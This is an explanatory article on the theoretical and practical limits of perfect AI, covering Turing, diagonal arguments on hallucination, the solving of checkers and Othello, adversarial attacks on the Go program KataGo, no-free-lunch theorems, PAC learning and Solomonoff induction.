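# Whether perfect AI is achievable: limits of learning, verification and flawless performance

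## What "perfect" could mean

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is a computer program that does work people associate with intelligence, such as playing chess, recognising a face or answering a question in plain English. These programs make mistakes, and the question of whether anyone could build one that doesn't is almost as old as the computer. Alan Turing, the British mathematician whose 1936 paper founded computer science, addressed this question in his *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, a talk to the London Mathematical Society about an electronic computer he was designing. He said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent".

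Turing gives his reason in the full text (Turing 2004, *The Essential Turing*). Logicians had proved that for certain logical systems, no mechanical test can separate the provable formulas from the unprovable ones with certainty. A machine that must be certain before it answers will therefore give no answer for some formulas. One might object that a human mathematician would look for new methods of proof and eventually settle the matter. Turing replied that mathematicians make mistakes when they try new techniques, so "fair play" means allowing the machine to give an occasional wrong answer instead of none. He added that the theorems put no limit on the intelligence of a machine that "makes no pretence at infallibility".

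Not everyone accepts the reply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* lists Roger Penrose among the reply's opponents. He denies that human slips matter here and holds that the mind can see truths that no formal system proves. In an article for The Conversation, republished by Naked Capitalism as *AI's Errors May Be Impossible to Eliminate*, Carlos Gershenson, who studies complex systems at Binghamton University, links Turing's remark to the fact that people learn from their mistakes. Turing's own point was narrower, that where no method settles every question, a machine must sometimes either withhold an answer or risk a wrong one.

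### Four standards

A system can fall short by withholding answers or by guessing, so "perfect" needs a definition before we can ask whether it is achievable. Here x is an input, f(x) is the right answer, and h(x) is the system's answer. Inputs come from some source, such as the scans a hospital takes in a year or the questions users type. A *distribution* describes how likely each possible input is. The *error rate* is the probability that the system's answer is wrong on an input from that distribution.

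The most demanding standard is to be always right:

h(x) = f(x) for every possible x.

People expect a pocket calculator to be right on every input. Two numbers of up to eight digits make 10¹⁶ possible pairs, and one wrong sum among them would fail this standard. A tester who checked a billion pairs a second would need nearly four months to go through them all. Many questions have more than one good answer. For these, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single correct answer, f(x), with a set of acceptable answers. This also covers questions that can't be answered yes or no. For example, the usual axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, and a system that reports this has answered correctly.

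A gentler standard is to be never wrong when it answers:

h(x) = f(x) or h(x) = "I don't know", for every possible x.

A careful pharmacist phones the doctor whenever a word on a handwritten prescription is unclear. Declining to answer in this way is called *abstention*. The drawback is that the system answers less often. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) measures this as coverage, the probability that the system answers. Designers can usually lower the error rate on the answered inputs by accepting lower coverage, but a system that always abstains is useless even though it never makes an error.

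Useful coverage without any errors is possible in some settings. Suppose an exam has a single pass mark, which a program has to learn from examples, and the program has seen a score of 40 fail and a score of 60 pass. Every pass mark that fits these examples gives the same verdict on scores up to 40 and on scores from 60 upwards, so the program answers there and abstains in between. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, it covers about 80% of candidates and cannot be wrong about any of them. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied this strategy of answering only where all the rules that still fit the data agree, and in 2010 they called it "perfect selective classification". *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) credits them with showing that it reaches the best coverage possible for a learner that may never err. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) describes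 a related model, "Knows What It Knows", in which the learner must recognise every input on which it might go wrong, abstain on all of them, and still answer a nontrivial number of the rest. The guarantee in the exam example depends entirely on there being one pass mark. If the examiners used a different mark for each class, the program could be wrong on any score, including those up to 40 and from 60 upwards.

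Other tasks defeat even a flawless reasoner, because the input does not contain enough to fix the answer. The sensible standard is then to be as accurate as the available information permits:

error rate of h = lowest error rate that any method could reach from the same x.

Gershenson gives the example of a model that receives only a dog's age, weight and height. It will probably separate Chihuahuas from Great Danes every time, but it may confuse an Alaskan malamute with a Doberman. Because those two breeds overlap on all three measurements, the data set a minimum error rate. A system that reaches this minimum is perfect by this standard, even if it still misidentifies many dogs.

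Engineers and insurers mostly work with a fourth standard, a failure rate below a stated tolerance, known with stated confidence:

Pr(error rate of h < ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here ε (epsilon) is the tolerance and 1 − δ (one minus delta) is the confidence. A maker of smoke alarms might claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one alarm in a thousand will fail to sound. The other 5% allows for the chance that the alarms tested were better than the rest. Suzuki and colleagues use the same form for programs that learn, where the doubt is about whether the training examples were representative. Turing's fallible machine could meet this standard, with ε as small as its makers could manage.

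### Worst case and average case

The claim that a system is always right, or never wrong when it answers, is a *worst-case claim*. It covers every possible input, however rare or contrived, so a single counterexample refutes it. A claim about an error rate is an *average-case claim*. It covers inputs drawn from a given distribution, and it can be true despite any number of counterexamples if they are rare enough.

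"Any number" includes infinitely many, because infinitely many inputs can together have a very small probability. Suzuki and colleagues illustrate this with whole numbers whose probabilities keep halving, and coin tosses follow the same pattern. If you toss a fair coin until it lands heads, the number of tails before that can be 0, 1, 2 or any larger whole number. The probability of getting i tails is (1/2)^(i+1), so 0 has probability 1/2 and 1 has probability 1/4. A system that handles every count below 20 correctly and every count from 20 upwards incorrectly fails on infinitely many inputs. Its error rate is the total probability of those inputs, which is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. If an improved version fails only from 30 upwards, the error rate drops to about one in a billion, but the system still fails on infinitely many inputs.

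Suzuki and colleagues grant that whether to accept an infinite set of failures with a tiny probability is not a mathematical question, and that the answer can depend on the application. Their argument for accepting it comes from data compression. Claude Shannon's source coding theorem guarantees short codes for a set of messages that is usually a small fraction of all possible ones. Messages outside the set can go wrong, but engineers accept this because such messages almost never occur.

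Even with an error rate of one in a million, a system that answers a billion questions a day makes about a thousand errors a day. An average-case claim also holds only for its own distribution of inputs. Someone who wants the coin system to fail can enter the number 25 instead of waiting for 20 tails in a row. Only a worst-case guarantee is sure to hold against a hostile user or after the source of the inputs changes, and such guarantees exist for some learners. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* discusses "mistake bounds", which cap the total number of errors a learning program will ever make, even if an adversary who knows its whole history picks each input.

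### The diagonal argument

The best-known case against perfect AI is a worst-case result with a proof short enough to give in full. It concerns *computable* functions, which are those that some computer program can work out, always finishing, if it has as much time and memory as it needs. A program is a finite piece of text, so we can in principle list all programs of a given kind by length and then alphabetically, as program 0, program 1, program 2 and so on. We can list the possible inputs the same way. If every input calls for a yes or a no, we can write the answers of the first four programs in a table, with programs as rows and inputs as columns.

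| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 0 | **yes** | no | no | yes |
| Program 1 | no | **no** | yes | yes |
| Program 2 | yes | yes | **yes** | no |
| Program 3 | no | yes | no | **no** |
| f | no | yes | no | yes |

The bottom row, f, reverses each answer on the bold diagonal. Program 0 answers yes to input 0, so f(0) is no; program 1 answers no to input 1, so f(1) is yes. The function f therefore differs from every program in the list on at least one input, so no program in the list computes it, however long the list is. Program 3, for example, matches f on the first three inputs but differs on the fourth. Georg Cantor invented this method to compare the sizes of infinite sets, and Turing used it in 1936 to prove that some well-defined problems have no mechanical solution.

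Whether a computer can work out f depends on the list. If a program can generate the list, then f is computable, because a computer can generate program i, run it on input i, wait for it to finish and give a different answer. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, apply this to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. All current models finish within a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, so they belong to a list that a program can generate. There is therefore a computable f that every one of them gets wrong on at least one input, whatever its design or training data. No program can generate the list of *all* programs that always finish. If one could, f would be computable, so it would have its own row in the table and would have to differ from itself. For that list f still exists, but no program computes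 it.

Xu and colleagues then strengthen the result from one error to infinitely many. If answers can be any text, not just yes or no, one can choose f(i) to differ from every answer that programs 0 to i give on input i. Program 0 is then wrong on every input, and program 20 is wrong on every input from 20 onwards.

The proof does not establish any particular error rate. For program 20, it shows only failure from input 20 upwards. Under the coin-toss distribution, those inputs come up about once in a million draws, and the corresponding figure for program 30 is once in a billion. Other distributions give other figures, some of them large, and the proof works identically for all of them. The function f also need not be one that anyone cares about, because it exists only to disagree with the programs in the list. A program that adds numbers correctly still does so, even though it has a row in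 the table.

The result is also compatible with a program that sometimes says "I don't know" but is never wrong when it answers. Xu and colleagues accept only f(x) as correct, so they count "I don't know" as an error. They rule out only a program that is always right about every computable f.

Patching a system may well improve it, but the theorem still applies to the patched system. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) uses a related construction, in which a problem refers to the AI system that has to solve it. Developers can train a successor that solves the problem, but the same construction then yields a new problem for the successor. The paper describes its results as worst-case and acknowledges that the system could still solve a vast number of interesting instances.

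A further obstacle is that even when a good system exists, there may be no way to produce it. The University of Cambridge described an example from a 2022 paper by Matthew Colbrook, Vegard Antun and Anders Hansen on neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on numerical settings that they usually learn from examples. For some problems, a stable and accurate network exists, but no algorithm can produce it, however much data the algorithm has. The researchers concluded that AI is reliable in specific areas and with specific methods, not that all AI is flawed.

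Researchers still disagree about how much this matters. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) uses the diagonal argument to call hallucination, a language model's plausible but false statements, "pervasive rather than exceptional". Suzuki and colleagues reply that such proofs cannot explain the failures people meet in practice, which they blame on the training data or the algorithm.

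## Checkers and Go: perfect play and superhuman play

The diagonal argument needs infinitely many inputs, so that every program in the list has its own input to fail on. Board games have only finitely many positions. Checkers (draughts in Britain) has about 5 × 10²⁰. A program that stored a best move for each position would never make a mistake, but the size of the table makes such a program hard to build.

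In 1989, a University of Alberta team led by Jonathan Schaeffer started building Chinook, a checkers program intended to beat the world champion, Marion Tinsley. Tinsley had lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. He narrowly beat Chinook in 1992, withdrew from the 1994 rematch because of illness, and died eight months later. By 1996 Chinook was much stronger than every human player, but it still fell short of perfect play, and nobody could say by how much. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) proved that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake.

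### Working from both ends

Part of the proof works backwards from finished games. The same method solves a much smaller game, in which two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player facing one or two counters takes them all and wins. A player facing three loses, because either move leaves the opponent with one or two. A player facing four or five can leave three, and so wins. Each result follows from the results for smaller piles, so nobody has to judge whether a pile looks promising.

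In checkers, the number of pieces corresponds to the size of the pile. The team's program solved the 120 positions with one piece, then the 6,972 with two, and continued until it had labelled all 39 trillion positions with up to ten pieces as wins, losses or draws. The databases for up to eight pieces took from 1989 to 1996, and then the work stopped because the rest of the problem was still too hard. When the team resumed in 2001, newer computers repeated those seven years of work in a month. The team finished the ten-piece databases in 2005.

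The endgame databases hold only about one in 13 million of all checkers positions. A database of every position might take up a million terabytes, even with excellent compression. Searching forwards from the start of the game also looks impractical. Schaeffer and colleagues made deliberately optimistic assumptions, including eight possible moves at each of 47 turns without a capture, and still got 8⁴⁷ positions, or about 10⁴².

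A proof can skip most of these positions. To show that Black cannot win with a certain opening move, it needs only one White reply that secures at least a draw. It can ignore White's other replies, but it must still cover every move Black could make next. Because one side needs only one good move at each of its turns, the best possible search halves the exponent, from 10⁴² positions to about 10²¹. Searching that many would still have taken more than a lifetime on the computers of 2007.

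The team therefore combined the two methods. The search ran forwards from the opening only until ten pieces were left, then looked up the answer. Captures are compulsory in checkers, which helped by clearing the board quickly. The forward search covered roughly 10¹⁴ positions, and about 50 computers worked on it continuously during the last year.

A computation of that length could easily contain an error. The team checked its results for consistency, and others independently verified some of the computations. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that a wrong value 40 moves into the game would be very unlikely to change the result for the starting position, because the error would have to carry back through the choice between alternatives at every earlier move. Schaeffer told the journalist Kenneth Chang that this was "a computational proof" and "certainly not a formal mathematical proof". The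 result is slightly less certain than one from formal verification, in which a machine checks every step of a mathematical proof.

### Three ways to solve a game

Researchers use "solved" in three senses. In an *ultra-weakly solved* game, they know the result of perfect play from the starting position but may not know how to achieve it. In Hex, for example, the first player can always win, but nobody knows the winning strategy on large boards. In a *weakly solved* game, they also know a strategy that secures this result from the starting position. In a *strongly solved* game, they know the result from every position that can arise.

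Checkers is weakly solved, which means that a program can play either colour from the start of the game and never lose. If its opponent blunders, though, the proof may not show how to win, because it only had to establish a draw. The strategy also doesn't cover many positions that the program would never allow to arise. The program is therefore always right only in games it plays from the start, and only if "right" means securing at least a draw.

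The Othello result has the same limits. Othello players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any enemy discs trapped in a line between two of their own. The game has around 10²⁸ positions, tens of millions of times as many as checkers. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, announced that it too is a draw. He started from the 2,958,551 positions that can arise with 50 squares still empty, leaving out mirror images and rotations, and used an existing program, Edax, to estimate who was ahead in each. He then picked 2,587 of them that would together prove the game a draw if his estimates for them were all correct. He confirmed that they were by solving about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, during which Edax examined some 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions.

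Much of this computing went into positions where one side already seemed to be winning easily. A strong player would ignore them, but a proof must cover them because a position that looks lost may not be. Takizawa describes his solution as "just above the criteria" for weak solving, since some positions still need a lot of computation during play. He does not guarantee that his software will exploit an opponent's blunder.

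### Why nobody can tell how good chess engines are

Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that chess has between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰ positions, roughly the square of the number for checkers. Nobody knows whether perfect chess is a draw. The backward method does work for the end of the game, and has produced *endgame tables*, which give the correct result for every position with up to seven pieces, including kings. For example, in the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov, Black had exactly one move that would have led to a draw. Analysts took about thirty years to establish this convincingly, and anyone can now look it up in the tables.

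Going from seven pieces to eight multiplies the work by almost a hundred. Lichess' *Op1*, an article on the free chess website, gives 4.2 × 10¹⁴ legal positions with seven pieces and 3.8 × 10¹⁶ with eight. The website now offers a partial eight-piece table, covering only positions where a white pawn and a black pawn block each other's path to promotion. These make up 1.3% of all eight-piece positions but about half of those that people reach in real games. Lichess does not expect a full eight-piece table soon.

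Outside the tables, nobody can even count an engine's mistakes. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) defines an error as a move that worsens the result the player could have forced. Applying this definition requires knowing that result, which nobody knows for most chess positions. If two engines drew all of a thousand games, nobody could tell from the results whether they had played perfectly or had both overlooked the same winning idea in every game.

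Researchers have found individual errors in strong chess engines. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2021) used the tables to measure the wrong moves of Leela Chess Zero, a leading engine, in endings with only three or four pieces. *Chess AI* (2021) describes a puzzle in which Leela failed to find a forced checkmate after analysing 60 million positions, more than nine-tenths of which followed from a single move. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) describes a test that can reveal errors even when the correct evaluation is unknown. The test compares Leela's evaluations of a position and its mirror image, which should have the same value. If the evaluations differ, at least one is wrong, but both could be wrong even if they agree, so passing millions of such checks would not prove that an engine's evaluations are correct.

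Simpler games that have been solved give some idea of how large the hidden gap might be. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained their own Connect Four program using the method of AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Researchers solved Connect Four decades ago, so the program's moves could be checked against a solver. The program chose a best move 79% of the time but made at least one error in each of its 60 test games. Some of these errors may have been harmless, because the solver ranks a quick win above a slow one. Adding the solver's best moves to the training raised the figure to 85%, but the program still didn't play a flawless game.

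The same remedy worked better in Chomp, a game in which players take turns biting pieces off a rectangular board and try to avoid a poisoned corner. On a 10 × 11 board, the program with the extra training played all 60 games without a mistake. When the researchers used random moves to reach positions it would not normally meet, it chose correctly in only 29 of 35. Evidently, a program can play without mistakes from the starting position and still make them in other positions.

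### A weak opponent that beats KataGo

Go has about 10¹⁷² positions, far too many for anyone to solve the game. Two players place black and white stones on a grid to surround territory, and they capture an opponent's group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. David Wu released the Go program KataGo in 2019. It was the strongest one publicly available when Wang, Gleave and colleagues set out to defeat it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022).

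KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning. It also looks ahead before each move, and researchers measure this search in *visits*, roughly the number of future positions it examines. The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits per move.

The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, by having it repeatedly play a fixed version of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not inspect its internal settings. The first adversary exploited the scoring rules. It led KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early while the adversary was ahead on points. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game. This worked 99.9% of the time. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, the adversary lost 1,000 out of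 1,000 games.

So the researchers trained another adversary, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, surrounded the ring, and captured it whole. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. With ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training this adversary used about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

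The adversary is a poor Go player. It beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to human amateurs. Its method is simple enough for a person to copy. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won more than 90% of the time. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone.

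### Attempts to train the weakness away

Wu's project responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of KataGo's practice games from positions with such rings. This soon protected KataGo against the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further against the improved KataGo, and the adversary won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, again by capturing a ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. They thought Go was unusually favourable for defence because the programs are far better than people and an attacker can only make legal moves. The first defence was Wu's, after he had added many more ring positions. For the second, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained a new adversary against KataGo, repeating this for nine rounds. For the third, they built a new Go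 program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's, in case KataGo's type was the source of the weakness. The table shows how often the adversaries won, including those from the earlier experiments.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10,000,000 | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
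| KataGo with ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo with more ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo with more ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

All of these adversaries won by capturing rings of stones. The variations look minor to a human player and are no harder to defend against, but a program that had learned to handle one kind of ring still lost to the next. Another adversary exploited a new weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and the rules then barred it from recapturing. This adversary won 91% of its games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits.

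The defences had some effect. After the arms race, one newly trained adversary won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that protecting a program against any one fixed adversary takes little computing, and they think that training against a large and varied enough collection might protect it fully. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing in the arms race as the defence did. Even if such training succeeded, the evidence would be that nobody had found a winning attack, which is weaker assurance than the checkers proof.

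### Why average strength was not enough

KataGo learned mostly from games against itself, so training lowered its error rate on the positions that arise between two strong and nearly identical players. If dangerous rings are rare in such games, misjudging them barely raises that error rate, and training does little to correct the mistake. Professionals and enthusiasts used KataGo for years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited the weakness. But an opponent looking for it can steer towards a ring in game after game. KataGo is therefore superhuman on average but not in the worst case.

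In theory, self-play should do better than this, because idealised versions of it provably converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Tseng and colleagues suspect that playing only copies of itself discourages a program from exploring, so it settles on a way of judging groups of stones that works in familiar positions but fails on rings. They have not proved this, but it is more likely given that a program with a different type of network also lost. Takizawa suspects a similar problem in Othello. Edax struggled with some of the lopsided positions his proof had to cover, perhaps because the program's estimates are poor for positions that rarely occur in real games.

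Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusual. They expected KataGo to have some weakness, because nobody can compute perfect play in so large a game, but they were surprised that such a strong program had one that a person could learn to use.

### What made checkers solvable

Fixed rules are the first of four features of checkers that made a proof possible. In chess, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, and some endings that are wins without this rule are draws with it. A table computed under one version of the rules can therefore be wrong under the other. The trick of passing early in Go likewise depended on a particular way of counting points.

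In checkers and Go, both players also see the whole board. In Fog of War chess, they see only the squares that their own pieces can reach. The best strategy then involves some randomness, because an opponent could exploit a predictable player, but random choices sometimes turn out badly. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) presents Obscuro, a superhuman program for this game, and shows a sequence that gives any beginner a small chance of beating it in two moves. Its designers deliberately accepted this risk. Even a perfect player can lose a game with hidden information, so perfection can only mean securing the highest average result that a player can guarantee against any opponent.

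The backward method eventually covers every position because the number of positions is finite. It also needs finished games with undisputed results, because every label in the checkers databases is worked out from those results.

Go also has all four features if the players agree on a scoring rule, and it remains unsolved. The method that solved checkers would in principle solve Go too, but Go has 10¹⁷² positions, more than the cube of the highest estimate for chess.

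## A learner that could master any pattern

Chinook's programmers knew the rules of checkers, so they could work out the right answer for a position. The designers of most AI systems don't know the rule they want a program to follow. They have only examples, such as photographs that people have labelled "cat" or "not cat", and the program has to find a rule that also labels new photographs correctly. A perfect learner could do this for any rule.

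### No free lunch

Suppose there are only three inputs, A, B and C, each labeled yes or no, so there are eight possible rules. A learner sees the correct labels for A and B and has to predict the label for C.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | no | no |
| 5 | no | yes | yes |
| 6 | no | yes | no |
| 7 | no | no | yes |
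| 8 | no | no | no |

If A is yes and B is no, only rules 3 and 4 fit. They disagree about C, so either prediction is right under one and wrong under the other. The other three combinations of labels for A and B also leave two rules that disagree about C. Every learner is therefore wrong about C under exactly four of the eight rules, which is no better on average than tossing a coin.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give a similar example in which someone guesses each morning whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty, based only on the previous days. Over three days, there are eight possible sequences of good and bad breakfasts, and 128 possible methods of guessing. Each method makes no mistakes in one sequence, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. This holds whether the method predicts that a run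 of bad breakfasts will continue or end.

David Wolpert proved the general result in the 1990s. Suppose there are m possible inputs and the learner sees n examples, where n is smaller than m. The learner could simply memorise the examples, so Wolpert counted only errors on inputs that were not among them. He then averaged evenly over every way in which the labels could depend on the inputs, including cases where the same input is sometimes a yes and sometimes a no. The result for two labels is

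average error rate on unseen inputs = 1/2

for every learner and every n below m. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. For example, a common way to choose between candidate rules is to test them on examples held back from training and keep the best. By Wolpert's average, keeping the worst is just as good.

The conclusion depends on weighting all possibilities equally. If the eight rules in the table are equally likely, C is equally likely to have either label, whatever the labels of A and B. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this even average can be seen as an explicit assumption that learning is impossible, and they find no good reason to make it.

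Real problems are very different from rules picked at random from all possible rules. If a program describes each photograph by 20 yes-or-no features, there are 2²⁰ possible descriptions, or about a million, and 2^1,048,576 possible rules for labelling them. Fewer than 2^1,001 of these rules can be written in 1,000 bits (zeros and ones) or fewer. Almost all of the others are little more than long lists of unrelated labels. Hardly anyone would want a program to learn them, but they largely determine the average over all rules because there are so many of them.

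The theorem rules out a learner that can learn every rule from data alone. Any learner that beats a coin toss on some rules must do worse than a coin toss on others. Researchers call a learner's built-in preference for some rules over others its *inductive bias*.

### A guarantee for a limited set of rules

*Probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, makes the bias explicit. Before seeing any examples, the designer chooses a set of rules, H, and assumes that the true rule is one of them. The learner then receives m independent examples from some distribution and picks any rule in H that fits them all. If H contains |H| rules and

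m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule has an error rate below ε on new inputs from the same distribution. Here ln is the natural logarithm. This is the engineer's standard of a failure rate below a stated tolerance, known with stated confidence.

The proof bounds the probability that any bad rule, meaning one with an error rate of ε or more, fits all m examples. A bad rule gets a single example right with probability at most 1 − ε, so it fits all m with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that any of them fits every example is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this bound to be at most δ and solving for m gives the formula.

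Suppose the designer allows every rule that can be described in exactly 100 bits, which makes 2¹⁰⁰ rules, and wants 99% confidence, so δ = 0.01. The two logarithms add up to about 73.9. An error rate below 1% then needs about 7,400 examples, and one below one in a million needs about 74 million. Widening the set of rules adds far fewer examples, since allowing one more bit doubles the number of rules but adds only about 70 examples at the 1% level.

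With these figures, m examples guarantee an error rate below 73.9/m. This bound approaches zero as m grows, but no finite number of examples brings it to zero. Rare inputs prevent a guarantee of zero error. Two rules in H might disagree on only one input, which turns up once in ten billion draws. A sample of 74 million examples has less than a 1% chance of containing that input, so both rules will probably fit the sample and the learner may pick the wrong one. A larger sample might contain the input, but the guarantee has to hold for every distribution, including those in which the input is even rarer.

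Learning a rule exactly is possible when no two rules in the set agree on almost every input. For example, suppose a panel has 100 switches, some of which are connected to a lamp. The lamp is off when every switch is down, and flipping any connected switch turns it on or off, like the two switches on a staircase. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible wirings, and any two of them produce different results in exactly half of all switch settings. This is because at least one switch is connected in one wiring but not in the other. Flipping that switch changes the lamp in only one of the wirings, so every setting where the results match pairs up with a setting where they differ.

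If the examples are random settings of the panel, every wrong wiring has an error rate of 1/2. With ε = 1/2, the formula gives 148 examples. A learner that finds a wiring consistent with all 148 can be 99% confident that it is the true one, which would predict all 2¹⁰⁰ settings correctly.

These guarantees assume that H contains the true rule. Putting every possible rule into H ensures this but makes the guarantees useless. For the photographs with 20 features, the formula would require about 73 million examples to reach an error rate of 1%, although there are only about a million possible inputs.

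Sterkenburg and Grünwald use this dependence on H to explain how learning theory can be consistent with Wolpert's theorem. Wolpert treats a learner as a fixed procedure that turns data into answers. Many standard methods also need a set of rules, which the user chooses for the problem. One such method picks the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the examples. For suitable sets, it provably does almost as well as the best rule in the set, given enough examples, whereas picking the rule with the most mistakes has no such guarantee. Some learners are therefore better than others, but only relative to the chosen set. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) adds that no set of rules has an absolute justification, because each is a poor choice in some situations. If the best rule in the set is wrong on 5% of inputs, more examples will not help the learner beat it. Some error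 may also be irreducible, whichever set is chosen.

### Solomonoff's universal predictor

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a learner whose set of rules would include every pattern that a computer program can produce. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, describes its task as predicting a sequence of zeros and ones, one bit at a time. Before each bit, the learner gives the probabilities of 0 and 1.

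One version of Solomonoff's predictor takes a weighted average of all computable predictors. The starting weights can be any positive numbers totaling at most one. If the programs are suitably coded, a natural choice is to give a predictor with a k-bit program a weight of 2^(−k), so that simpler predictors start with more influence. After each bit, the method multiplies each predictor's weight by the probability that predictor gave to the bit, then rescales all the weights. If one predictor gave the bit a probability of 0.9 and another gave it 0.1, the first predictor's weight grows ninefold relative to the second's.

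To measure the errors, let p be the probability that a predictor gave to the bit that actually came next. Its loss on that bit is −log₂ p. A confident correct prediction, with p = 1, costs nothing, while p = 1/2 costs one bit and p = 1/4 costs two. For any computable predictor with starting weight w,

total loss of the combined predictor − total loss of that predictor ≤ −log₂ w.

The combined predictor gives a whole sequence a probability equal to a weighted sum of the individual predictors' probabilities. This sum is at least as large as any one of its terms, so it is at least w times the probability that the chosen predictor gives. Taking logarithms gives the bound, which holds for every sequence and does not grow with its length.

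Suppose a sequence follows a fixed pattern that one predictor, with a 1,000-bit program, gets exactly right. That predictor has zero loss and a weight of 2^(−1,000), so the combined predictor's total loss is at most 1,000 bits. The combined predictor loses at least one bit each time it gives the correct bit a probability of 1/2 or less, so this can happen at most 1,000 times, even if the sequence goes on forever. After the last such mistake, it always favours the correct bit, although the bound does not limit when that mistake will come.

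No computer can run this predictor. To calculate the average, a program would need a list of all the computable predictors, and the diagonal argument shows that no program can generate a complete list of programs that always finish. Leonid Levin, who made Solomonoff's idea rigorous, used a wider class that includes programs that may stop producing output. A program can list all of these, and it can approximate the probability of a whole sequence from below. But predicting the next bit means dividing one such probability by another, and the approximation to the quotient can move up as well as down. It converges, but in general no program can tell how close it has come.

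No predictor that runs on a computer can learn every computable pattern. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument for this in 1963, directed against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of learning from experience. Given any such predictor, a program can build a sequence one bit at a time by running the predictor at each step and choosing a bit to which it gives a probability of 1/2 or less. The sequence is a computable pattern because a program generates it, yet the predictor never learns it.

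The resulting pattern may be very simple. If a predictor first guesses 0 and then always guesses that the last bit will repeat, Putnam's procedure produces 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and the predictor is wrong every time. A better predictor would detect the alternation, but the same procedure would produce a different sequence that it would also get wrong every time.

Solomonoff called his predictor a kind of "gold standard", but Sterkenburg doubts that it can serve as an ideal for real systems to approach as they get more computing power. Any approximation that a computer can run loses the one property that made the original special, its success on every computable pattern. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and for any predictor that a computer can run, one can choose a language in which it counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's. Trying to get closer to the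 ideal therefore gives no reason to prefer one practical method over another. Sterkenburg thinks it more useful to ask which assumptions a given learner makes and where they hold.

### Powerful predictors are complex

No computable predictor can learn every pattern, and in 2006 Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that a short one cannot learn even all the reasonably simple ones. He measured the complexity of a sequence by the length of the shortest program that generates it, and measured the complexity of a predictor in the same way. By his definition, a predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, however late.

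A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. One that always guesses 0 will learn any sequence that is all zeros from some point on, even if a million random digits come first. Learning *every* sequence up to a given complexity requires a complex predictor. Putnam's construction needs only a copy of the predictor and a short instruction to do the opposite of what it predicts, so the sequence that defeats a predictor is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. If a predictor learns every sequence with a program of up to n bits, the sequence that defeats it must need more than n bits. The predictor's program must therefore be at least about n bits long.

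Legg also showed that there are predictors only slightly longer than this minimum. His construction runs all programs of up to n bits side by side and compares their output with the sequence so far. It must contain the exact number of these programs that produce bits forever, because it uses that number to determine when to stop waiting for more output. The number exists for every n, but no general method can calculate it.

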